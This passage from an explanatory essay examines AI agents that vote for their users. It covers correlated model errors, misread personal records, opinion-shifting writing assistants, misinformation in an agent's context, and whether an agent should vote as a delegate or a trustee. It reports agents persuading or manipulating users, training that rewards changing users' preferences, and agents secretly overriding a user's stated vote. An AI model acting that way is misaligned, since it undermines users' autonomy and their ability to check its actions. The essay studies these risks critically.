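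Yes still wins on average, with 50.8 percent of the vote. The yes count averages 5,080, with a standard deviation of about 46, so yes gets a majority about 96 percent of the time. The group therefore usually gets the result it wanted, even though about 3,000 agents vote against their users' wishes.

Now suppose the agents are much more accurate but share a bias. They cast the correct vote for every no voter and the wrong vote for only 5 percent of yes voters, perhaps because they all run on the same model and it makes an error on one clause of the proposal. The yes side loses 260 votes and ends with 4,940, or 49.4 percent.

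| | Agents that are right | Expected yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People vote for themselves | – | 5,200 | Yes wins |
| Independent 30% errors | 70% | 5,080 | Yes wins about 96% of the time |
| A shared bias flips 5% of yes votes | 97.4% | 4,940 | No wins |

The agents' average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the election will produce the right result. If a share s of voters want yes, and agents are wrong for a share a of yes voters and a share b of no voters, the expected yes vote is s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b. When a and b are equal, random errors only narrow the lead. But if agents are wrong for 30 percent of yes voters and 25 percent of no voters, the expected yes vote in our example, where 52 percent want yes, is 48.4 percent, and yes will almost certainly lose.

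Differences of this size occur in practice. In the 2020 American sample, Claude was wrong about 15.2 percent of the voters. Errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, but the overall vote shares were still off by 3.1 points, enough to reverse a 52–48 result if the error went against the majority. In the 2012 sample, Llama's overall error was 8.3 points.

Small groups have a further problem because random errors are less likely to cancel out with few votes. If 42 of the 80 members of Ana's co-operative want the heat pumps and each agent has an independent 30 percent chance of being wrong, the expected number of yes votes is 40.8. Even without bias, yes then gets a majority only about 53 percent of the time.

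### Why agents make the same mistakes

Agents can misjudge different people in the same way, because they fall back on the same defaults where records are thin. They are even more likely to share errors when applying a profile, because they all read the same proposal. If they all run on a model that underestimates what a heat pump saves, they will all make that mistake on Friday, and the proposal will lose votes from members who care about savings.

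Asking the same model several times doesn't remove these errors. Qi and colleagues had Claude predict each voter's choice five times and took the majority answer, but all five predictions were the same for over 99 percent of the voters. So an agent can't tell from the consistency of its answers whether it should ask its user.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with usually 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by 32 percent if the correlation is 0.2.

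The pattern is similar on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. In the Brazilian experiment, a majority vote of the language models also did no better than single models at estimating the group's preferences.

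It is less clear whether using agents from different companies would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer, which is an argument for mixing developers, but also among more accurate models, so the problem could grow as models improve. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors were strongly correlated across questions, and were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than between families.

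These three kinds of test have the same right answers for everyone, but the right vote depends on the voter. A shared factual mistake changes only the votes that depend on that fact. We therefore can't use the correlations to estimate what share of votes would go wrong together. Still, the American and German studies show that votes and voting advice can also err in a common direction.

The agents' software can also introduce the same error into many people's votes. Low and Duys give the example of a proposed ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards supporting the ban if the agent first asks about children's mental health, and towards opposing it if the agent first asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. A popular voting agent could put the same leading question to every parent in the country, far more people than a human canvasser could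 reach.

In some elections, the voting rule can limit the damage from a bias that AI agents share. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated over 50,000 voters in 363 real elections. Results were fairer, and AI agents represented people more fairly, under proportional methods such as *equal shares*, which gives every voter an equal part of a budget to spend on the projects they support. If a shared bias shifts a few percent of the votes, a proportional method might drop one small project and keep the rest. In a vote with only two possible outcomes, the same shift can reverse the result.

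An organisation could check for a shared bias by asking a random sample of members to vote for themselves and comparing their votes with their agents'. In the example with the 5 percent bias, a sample of 1,000 voters would contain about 26 mismatches, and in every one the person would have voted yes and the agent no. With balanced 30 percent errors, there would be about 300 mismatches, about half in each direction, so the direction of the mismatches is a better warning than their number. The organisation would have to make this comparison before it announced the result, and the people in the sample would have to study the proposal themselves.

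## How a person's records misrepresent them without any attacker

The agents in these tests worked from interviews and surveys, which recorded what people said and mostly meant. Ana's agent has to work from two years of files that nobody prepared for it. Other people wrote some of the text, Ana wrote some of it without being serious, and an AI assistant wrote part of the rest. Such records can lead the agent to cast a wrong vote even though nobody tried to mislead it.

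### Other people's words

Ana once pasted the board's leaflet on heat pumps into a chat and asked for a summary. She also forwarded a neighbour's long message for help with a reply. Both texts reached the agent through her account. Her request for a summary makes clear that she didn't write the leaflet, but the agent can easily lose that request when it condenses the chat into a one-line memory entry.

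The damage depends on whether the doubtful messages have separate origins or a common one. If, as before, supporters of the plan write a supportive message 75 percent of the time and opponents 25 percent, each supportive message that the agent takes as Ana's own triples the odds that she supports the plan. Five such messages raise even odds to 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6 percent.

Now suppose Ana shares a tablet with a flatmate who always praises the plan, and each message independently has a 40 percent chance of being the flatmate's. The chance that a message is supportive is then:

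- if Ana supports the plan: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85
- if Ana opposes the plan: 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55

Each message multiplies the odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.55. Five messages bring the odds to 8.8 to 1, a probability of 89.8 percent.

Finally, suppose the five messages are paragraphs of one unsigned document. There is a 40 percent chance that it is the board's leaflet, which only ever praises the plan, and a 60 percent chance that it is Ana's own notes. The paragraphs are now either all hers or all foreign, so the agent has to work out the chance of getting all five at once:

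- if Ana supports the plan: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75⁵ = 0.542
- if Ana opposes the plan: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25⁵ = 0.401

The odds are only 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57.5 percent. Under Buterin's rule, the agent should ask Ana about an important vote that it would otherwise have cast with near certainty.

Repetition from a single doubtful source therefore adds little evidence, and it can even reduce the estimate. The estimate would be 60.7 percent after one paragraph of praise, 62.8 percent after two and only 52.0 percent after ten. A supporter writes something critical a quarter of the time, so unbroken praise raises the chance that the document is a leaflet, from 40 percent at the start to 85 percent by the fifth paragraph. If one of the five paragraphs had been critical, the document could not have been a leaflet, and the estimate would have been 96.4 percent.

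Real leaflets sometimes admit a drawback, so the effect would be weaker in practice. But an agent should still check how many sources the messages come from before it counts each message as separate evidence. Asking Ana whether she wrote the document would settle the authorship of all five paragraphs.

### Jokes, rehearsals and old opinions

Text that Ana did write can still mislead an agent. After three days without hot water she wrote, "Wonderful, I do love our boilers", which an agent could store as a preference for gas. A typo can also reverse her meaning, since "I'm now in favour" and "I'm not in favour" differ by one letter. Before a members' meeting, she had the agent write the strongest possible speech against heat pumps, which left several hundred words against the plan in the chat. A supporter who expects objections has as much reason to ask for that speech as an opponent has, so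 the request is almost no evidence of how she would vote.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested memory systems on simulated chat histories that included sarcasm, typos and weak evidence, none of which should have changed the user's profile. The eight systems wrongly stored between 8.9 and 41.2 percent of these remarks as preferences, and the paper's own system had the lowest rate. A filter that accepted only text from the user's own channel still stored 19.6 percent, because sarcastic remarks also come from the user. Language models wrote the chats, so the results are better for comparing systems than for estimating how often a real agent would make these mistakes.

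The system with the worst rate gave priority to whatever the user had said most recently. This did help when users changed their minds, as the system followed 85.7 percent of the genuine changes in the simulated histories, compared with 62.8 percent for a fixed summary of the user.

An agent can instead keep an old opinion but give it less weight. Suppose Ana wrote five posts against heat pumps two years ago, and there is a 30 percent chance that she has since changed sides. The posts make it almost certain that she opposed heat pumps then, but the chance that she opposes them now is only about 70 percent, and more posts from the same period can't raise it. A single recent message may be better evidence of her current view than all her older posts.

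### What Ana writes where the chair can read it

Ana praised the plan on the forum partly to please the chair. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure *preference falsification*. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that preference falsification can keep an unpopular arrangement in place, because each person who hides an objection makes the other objectors feel more alone. He used this to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked stable until shortly before they fell in 1989.

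An agent can allow for the audience in its observation model. Suppose that on this forum 90 percent of supporters' posts about the plan are supportive, but so are 60 percent of opponents' posts. A supportive post then multiplies the odds of a yes by only 1.5. A critical post divides them by four, because people who criticise a plan in front of its sponsor probably mean it. After three supportive posts and one critical post, the agent puts the chance of a yes at 46 percent, compared with 90 percent when it assumed that people write freely.

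The agent has to correct differently for each place and person. Ana may be frank with her sister and careful on the forum, while a neighbour who enjoys quarrelling with the chair may exaggerate his opposition on the forum. The pressure also affects the agent's starting odds if it estimates general support for the plan from other members' posts.

How an agent should vote also depends on whether the ballot is secret. Ana can vote against a plan she has praised if the ballot is secret, but in a show of hands she might vote for it despite disliking it, and a delegate must then vote yes. An agent that follows her private opinion in a public ballot would reveal something she had chosen to hide. This is a practical problem for DAOs, where anyone can often look up how a member voted.

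### Clicks and reading time

Suppose a log of Ana's reading time shows that, of all her saved articles, she spent the longest on a bitter comment thread about noisy heat pumps. An agent can't tell from this log alone whether she wants more threads like it or would rather avoid them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this kind of evidence to a party guest emptying a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell whether the guest would like a refill or would rather have the bowl moved out of reach.

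Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can decide whether to stop only when an item has no such appeal. If half of the items appeal to the impulsive self, the person in this model reads, on average, one more item after the reflective self has had enough. If nine in ten do, the average is nine more. A longer session can therefore mean that the material was more valuable or merely harder to put down. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences, which seems right for a vote, since voting is usually deliberate.

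What people engage with can differ from what they say they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked to maximise engagement and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. But when asked which tweets they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked.

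Some kinds of reaction are better evidence of a person's values than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that American users of X stated in a survey with the values expressed in posts they reacted to. The correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, and for likes it was 0.25 and 0.22. For replies it was −0.07 and 0.06, probably because people often reply to argue. The evidence on replies is thin, since they made up only 6.8 percent of reactions and the researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people.

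Ana's agent can read her replies instead of just counting them, as a feed algorithm does. But it can't tell from reading time what she thinks. An hour on the thread about noise shows that the subject held her attention, which may be a reason to ask her about noise but is hardly a reason to vote no.

### Text written with an AI assistant

Much of what people now post has passed through an AI writing assistant. Because the user approved the text, an agent might reasonably treat it as a direct statement. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such text represents the writer. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. An AI model wrote another paragraph on each proposal, based on the person's numerical rating, notes or full text, and the person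 could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Other people then judged the writers from the paragraphs, without knowing which ones were AI-assisted.

With AI help, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Those who had seemed unusually unsure in their own paragraphs gained the most apparent confidence, 18.3 points, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6. This is a problem for a voting agent that should ask the user when it is unsure, because the AI-assisted text hides the hesitation that would have prompted a question.

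Writers' approval was a weak check on the AI's text. They edited its paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of their edits were small. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and about half of those times they said it reflected their opinion better. Some of them may have been right, since the study compares AI-assisted text with what people wrote unaided, and someone who writes badly may seem less certain than they are. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, and warning them that it might had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text.

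Röttger and colleagues also tried instructing the model to preserve the writer's position, which didn't significantly help. When they instead generated several versions and picked the one predicted to distort the writer's position least, the added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent, which gives companies little commercial reason to adopt this method.

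AI help can also blur a position instead of sharpening it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70 percent increase in essays that took no side. This may differ from Röttger's result because Röttger's models were given the writer's position, whereas these users could let the model supply the argument. Users also chose how much to rely on the model, so people without a firm view may have relied on it more.

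Even when a writer asks only for grammar corrections, the content can change. In one example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In the corrected version, America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". If Ana's objection to heat pumps were corrected in the same way, her agent could mistake her opposition for conditional support. The agent should therefore use her first draft or notes wherever it has them.

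### When the assistant changes the writer's mind

The problem is worse if the assistant changes what Ana thinks. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, while the others received suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly configured to argue for or against social media.

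People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone, although they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Their opinions also shifted, with 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media saying in a survey after the task that it is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced.

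*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by an overlapping team, later reported the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. When people were warned before or after the task, "their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. In both studies the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose and surveyed people soon after the task, so the results don't show how much an ordinary assistant changes opinions or for how long.

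If an assistant has really changed Ana's mind, the post it helped her write now describes her opinion correctly. A delegate should vote accordingly, and it would pass an accuracy test. The objection is that the opinion came partly from a program that was only supposed to help her express herself.

### An agent that learns from a user it has influenced

The writing assistant and the voting agent may be the same program. Suppose Ana's agent infers that she probably supports the heat pump plan and drafts a supportive forum post for her. She is busy and leaves the post unchanged. It then enters her records, where the agent treats it as evidence that she supports the plan.

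This can go wrong even if the agent never changes her mind. Suppose she would let the draft stand 90 percent of the time as a supporter and 70 percent of the time as an opponent. Her approval should then multiply the odds that she is a supporter by about 1.3, but an agent that mistakes the post for something she wrote unprompted will triple them. If it starts from even odds, it will be 99.6 percent sure that she is a supporter after five posts, when it should be 78 percent sure. The agent should store its drafts as guesses, as it does its votes, and treat her approval as weak evidence, because she may only have been avoiding the trouble of rewriting the draft.

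The loop is harder to deal with when Ana's opinion does change. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the AI made them more biased. Experiments on voters have also found that AI can change political opinions.

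Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American presidential election. Talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), another large study, found that chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with information, and that the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

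Posts that agents help write can also influence other people. In a June 2026 experiment, Röttger and colleagues showed political paragraphs to 7,996 readers. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than paragraphs people had written alone, and 2.9 points further where the AI had most changed how the writer came across. Ana's agent could persuade her neighbours with a conviction it added to her post.

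A personal agent could push its user towards the model's default while trying to give good advice, even though it would not normally have instructions to persuade, as the chatbots in the election experiments did. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans on issues that divide experts. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default 57 percent of the time when it predicted how each person would vote, and 72 percent of the time when it considered what would be best for them in the long term. Advice based on the same judgements would nudge many users in the same direction, and their agents would then correctly report that support had grown.

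Training could make this worse. A company might reward an agent whenever its user approves of a vote it has cast. If Ana has no firm view on ten proposals, the agent might guess right on five, but it could win her approval on all ten by persuading her beforehand. Carroll and colleagues show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing its users' preferences, even when nobody designed it to do so.

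They also compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either left room for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. Ana's case shows why. If the company judges the agent by what she wanted at the start, showing her the engineers' report can only lower its score, because she might change her mind. If it judges the agent by what she wants afterwards, the agent can score as well by persuading her as by understanding her.

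An agent can at least record its own influence. It can ask Ana which way she leans before it explains the heat pump proposal, and again after she has read the explanation. If many members shift in the same direction after reading explanations from the same model, the co-operative has a reason to check what those explanations left out.

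## What fake news in a person's history does to the inferred vote

A false news story can also change how Ana's agent votes. Suppose a local website reports that the contractor the board has chosen took deposits from three other buildings and never did the work. The report is invented. Ana opened it, saved it and forwarded it to a neighbour, so it now appears in several of her records. It could affect the vote in three ways:

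- The agent takes her reading or forwarding of the report as a sign that she agrees with it.
- The agent treats the report as fact when it judges the proposal, whatever Ana thinks of it.
- Ana believes the report and would vote no herself.

If the agent misread why Ana forwarded the report, or relied on a report she never believed, it made a mistake she would want fixed. But if she believes the report, an agent that votes no has predicted her vote correctly. People disagree about whether it should cast that vote.

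### Sharing a story without believing it

People often share stories that they wouldn't call accurate. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 headlines from social media, half of them false. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate, and others whether they would consider sharing it. Participants were 55.9 percentage points more likely to rate a true headline as accurate than a false one, but only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing it. When a false headline suited their politics, 37.4 percent would consider sharing it and 18.2 percent rated it as accurate.

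These figures limit how strongly a share can indicate belief. Even if everyone who would have rated such a headline accurate also shared it, believers would make up only 49 percent of the sharers (18.2 ÷ 37.4). The maximum is 31 percent for a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests, which 51.1 percent of Republicans would consider sharing and 15.7 percent rated accurate.

The main reason seems to be that people don't think about accuracy when they share. In another experiment, the researchers asked some participants to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Based on the difference this made, they attributed 51 percent of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, 33 percent to mistaken belief and 16 percent to people willing to share headlines they knew were false.

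*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) describes a model of sharing in which people weigh only some of the things they care about at any one moment. Suppose Ana assigns a value of 2 to warning a neighbour and −3 to passing on a story she finds doubtful. If she considers both, the total is −1 and she doesn't forward the story. If she thinks only of her neighbour, the total is 2 and she does. An agent that assumes she weighed everything would then wrongly conclude that she found the story credible.

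Some people also share false stories because they find them funny or want to point out that they are false, according to The Conversation's *Some people who share fake news on social media*. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts and found that people had shared about 75 percent of links without clicking on them.

Seeing a story is even weaker evidence. Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* that 37 popular false articles could have reached Twitter users 16.5 million times, but that only 5.8 million of these cases (35 percent) involved someone likely to believe the article. For 102 true articles, the figure was 76 percent. These estimates are rough because the researchers counted every follower of a sharer as exposed and inferred belief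 from political leaning alone.

Sharing a story is still some evidence that a person believes it. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true. Not sharing a story is weaker evidence of disbelief. In *Information battleground*, on a scale from 0 to 1, people's average belief in false stories about Tanzania was 0.44, but their average willingness to share them was only 0.28. So Ana might believe a report that she never forwarded.

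Copying any of these percentages into an observation model would be risky. Most come from surveys about what people would share, which can differ from what they do share. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, 52.1 percent of participants said they would share a false article about vaccines and infertility, but only 13.8 percent did when given the chance. Belief also varies by country. Arechar, Allen and colleagues found in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* that participants in India believed false claims about COVID-19 more than twice as much as those in the United Kingdom.

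Sharing a story may reveal more about which side someone is on than about what they believe. In the first American experiment, participants were 19.3 points more willing to share a headline if it suited their politics, over three times the effect of whether it was true. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* likewise found that people share more of what fits their beliefs. Suppose 36 percent of the plan's opponents would forward the report about the contractor, and 18 percent of its supporters. Ana's forwarding it then doubles the odds that she opposes the plan, raising the probability from 50 to 67 percent if the chances were even before. The gap is probably smaller in a housing co-operative, where a supporter has just as much reason as an opponent to warn a neighbour about a crooked contractor.

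The agent should therefore store what happened ("forwarded a report about the contractor on 3 March") and leave out the conclusion that she believes it. It should also count opening, saving and forwarding the same report as one piece of evidence, since she may have done all three in one minute of curiosity.

### When the agent takes the story as fact

An agent that draws no conclusion about Ana from the report may still have it in its context when it reads the board's proposal, and language models often accept what they find in their context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models a misleading passage with each question. When the models answered instead of declining, they repeated the planted falsehood 59.6 percent of the time and gave the right answer 4.3 percent of the time. With the correct passage, they answered 53 to 73 percent of the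 same questions correctly.

A larger model knows more, so it might reject more false passages about well-known subjects. But its training data is unlikely to cover Ana's contractor, so it would have to judge the report by its source or look for other evidence. Models may give too much weight to the apparent source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models pushed back less against false statements attributed to a textbook than against those attributed to a friend. The models often failed to object clearly to a claim even though they could identify it as false when asked to check it.

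Deleting the article may not help either. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) studied AI agents that arranged meetings through a shared message board, where some agents lied that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the lie and asked the agent again whether the person was travelling. When the agent could see the full conversation, 58 percent of the answers were false. Removing the most influential message lowered the share only to 50 percent, because other messages repeated the claim. Removing every message that supported the claim lowered it to 2 percent. Ana's agent might have the report in the saved article, her message to the neighbour, the neighbour's reply and its own notes, and it would have to find all four.

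Asking the agent whether the contractor is honest is a poor way to check for this problem, because the answer is a poor guide to the vote, judging by Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026). They trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8 percent of the time. But in a game that depended on the same facts, they chose the false option only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on truthful documents. These models learned the falsehoods in training, as a model trained further on Ana's records might. The gap could differ for an agent that reads a false report in its context.

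Text can also shift a model's decision without giving a good reason to change it. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), eight models made 24 everyday organisational decisions, each between a more and a less cautious option. Before some decisions, the models read an account of things going well or badly. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option 41 percent of the time with no account, 83 percent after a positive account and 1 percent after a negative one. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 50 percent with no account to almost zero after a negative one. The researchers ran both models without step-by-step reasoning, which might have reduced these effects. However, reasoning made the effects larger in the one open model they tested both ways.

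An account of failures may be a fair reason for caution, so Zheng and colleagues also gave five open models a shopping task with a single correct answer, along with reviews of features the customer hadn't asked about, such as packaging. The reviews more than doubled the chance of picking the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised its chance of being picked by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. In another test, the same models became more willing to accept false claims about wind energy after reading about unrelated everyday activities.

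When Zheng and colleagues replaced a real Reddit opinion about energy with one for the opposite side, the models' choices moved by 40 points. Reminding the models to stay objective removed only 15 to 20 percent of such effects, and delivering the text as the result of a web search or other tool didn't reliably help either. They suggest having one step extract the relevant facts, with their sources, and a separate step decide from those facts alone. For Ana, the deciding step would see her values, the proposal and any court judgments against the contractor, but not the article. The researchers haven't tested this design, and the extracting step could leave out or distort something important.

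### Ana's values and her beliefs

Suppose instead that Ana has read the report and believes it. On some scale of how much she wants things, heat pumps are worth +10 to her if the contractor is honest and −20 if not. If she puts the chance of fraud at p, the expected value of a yes vote is:

10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

Before the report, she thought there was a 10 percent chance of fraud. That gave a yes vote an expected value of +7, so she would have voted yes. The report raises the chance to 60 percent in her mind, which lowers the expected value to −8, so she votes no. She would break even at a one-third chance of fraud. The values she puts on the outcomes of a yes vote, +10 without fraud and −20 with it, are the same before and after the report.

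She was right to react so strongly only if such reports are strong evidence of fraud. Going from 10 to 60 percent means raising the odds of fraud from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. If the website runs stories like this about dishonest firms only twice as often as about honest ones, the odds should double. The chance of fraud would then be 18 percent, and she should still vote yes. A factor of 4.5 would bring her to the break-even point, so a false report can reverse her vote even if she has considerable doubts about it.

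An agent that sees only the "no" can't tell what changed. Ana would also vote no if she still put the chance of fraud at 10 percent but valued heat pumps from an honest contractor at less than 2.2. The agent might therefore wrongly record that she has stopped caring about the climate. An assistant is likely to make this mistake if it stores desires much more often than beliefs, as ChatGPT did in the donated chat histories.

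Ana would vote the same way on Friday under either explanation, but her later votes would differ. If her values have changed, she will probably also oppose solar panels next year, even from another firm, whereas she may support them if only her belief has changed. The agent could find out which has changed by asking whether she would vote yes if an independent check cleared the contractor. It could then store her preference with its reason, as "opposes the plan while she thinks the contractor may be dishonest".

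### Which vote represents her

Suppose the agent has good evidence that the report is false, but Ana still believes it when voting closes. An agent acting as her delegate votes no, as she would, while one acting as her trustee votes yes because that serves her better.

The case for voting no begins with her autonomy, because the vote is hers and nobody checks human voters' facts before counting their ballots. A critic would answer that the website has already interfered with her choice, and that a no vote defeats her own aims and serves whoever invented the story. But one deception doesn't entitle her agent to overrule her in secret. Telling her the truth could give her back control, while a secret yes vote would leave her still misinformed and unaware of how her agent voted.

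Accountability is another reason to prefer a delegate. Ana can check a delegate's vote against her own opinion, whereas a trustee can defend almost any vote by claiming that she would have agreed had she known more. However, delegates carry their users' false beliefs into the vote. If 42 of the 80 members would support the plan knowing the truth, a false story that turns two of them against it produces a tie. Ordinary elections have the same weakness, and the usual remedy is to correct the story in public, where the contractor, the board and the website can all respond. If 80 agents running on the same model silently corrected the story instead, an error in the model could affect many votes at once, just as the false story could.

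Defenders of the yes vote can appeal to the economist John Harsanyi. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the manifest preferences people show in what they say and do from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind. He thought only true preferences should count towards social welfare. On this account, Ana's true preference is yes.

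Nobody knows how Ana would vote if she were fully informed. Learning everything relevant might change her values as well as her beliefs, and a language model asked to imagine her may just supply its own views. The agent can avoid much of this problem by correcting only one checkable belief. It would keep her +10 and −20, put the chance of fraud back to 10 percent and get +7.

Even then, the agent has to be right that the report is false. Suppose fraud is certain if the report is true and has a 10 percent chance if it is false. A yes vote is better by Ana's own values only if the agent is more than 74 percent sure the report is false. Harsanyi was also describing what a moral observer should count as good for people, which doesn't settle who may cast their votes.

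Robert Goodin's essay *Laundering Preferences* (1986) comes closer to that question. It argues that a government can respect people without counting every preference exactly as they express it, partly because people may want some of their own preferences to carry no weight. Ana might well say in advance, "If I'm against something because of a story that turns out to be invented, ignore the story." An agent that follows this instruction is carrying out her wishes. But somebody has to decide which preferences to launder, and a rule for preferences based on false stories can easily expand to cover those based on views the model labels mistaken. Ana could limit this by restricting the rule to factual claims, naming the sources she trusts to settle them, and requiring the agent to report every vote the rule changes.

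Burke went further and told his electors that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". His argument relied partly on members of Parliament hearing evidence in debate that their electors hadn't heard. An agent that has read the engineers' report and checked the court records is in a similar position. But Burke's electors knew how he had voted and could vote him out, and he gave up the Bristol seat in 1780 when he was heading for defeat. Ana could dismiss her agent just as easily, provided it tells her when it has voted against her stated view.

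On balance, the case for the delegate is stronger, unless Ana has authorised something else. Most defences of the trustee work only if she has agreed to the rule beforehand and can see how the agent applied it.

### How much information changes votes

The dispute matters because better information appears to change how people vote. Larry Bartels estimated its effect in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using surveys from the six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. He compared people who were alike in income, education, religion and other respects but differed in how much they knew about politics, and used the best-informed to estimate how the others would have voted with full information. He estimated that full information would change the typical voter's chance of supporting a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate,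 but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters.

Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Full information shifted many of the results by several points, and on some questions it changed which side had the majority.

Both methods assume that an uninformed person, once informed, would think like an informed person with the same background. But well-informed people may differ in ways the surveys don't record, such as having friends who argue about politics. *Deliberative polls*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, avoid this assumption by measuring how the views of a random sample of people change after they read balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. Texas electricity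 companies held several such polls in the late 1990s, and the share of participating customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths.

This is a large change on a question much like Ana's. But the participants also spent a weekend with other people, thinking about the public interest, so facts may not have been the only cause. They changed their own minds and could have refused to, whereas Ana has no chance to object if an agent predicts the result of such a weekend for her.

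Correcting a single falsehood sometimes has no effect on the vote. *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2020) reports an experiment in which Barrera, Guriev and colleagues showed French voters misleading claims that Marine Le Pen had made about immigration before the 2017 presidential election. The claims made people more likely to say they would vote for her. Adding the official figures corrected what people believed but didn't reverse the effect on their voting intentions. The figures may have drawn more attention to immigration, or the false numbers may never have been people's real reason for supporting her.

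An agent that puts the right number into a formula like 10 − 30p would have predicted these voters badly. The formula probably suits Ana better, since a contractor's honesty matters more to a building project than one statistic does to a presidential election. But the agent shouldn't assume Ana would vote yes just because it has removed the reason she gave for voting no.

### What happens when models act as trustees

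Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles using invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote from a short biography. As trustees, they scored how well a yes and a no vote would serve the person, either over six five-year periods or in the short and long term. A formula then picked the option with the higher total, and the researchers could vary how much weight it gave the future.

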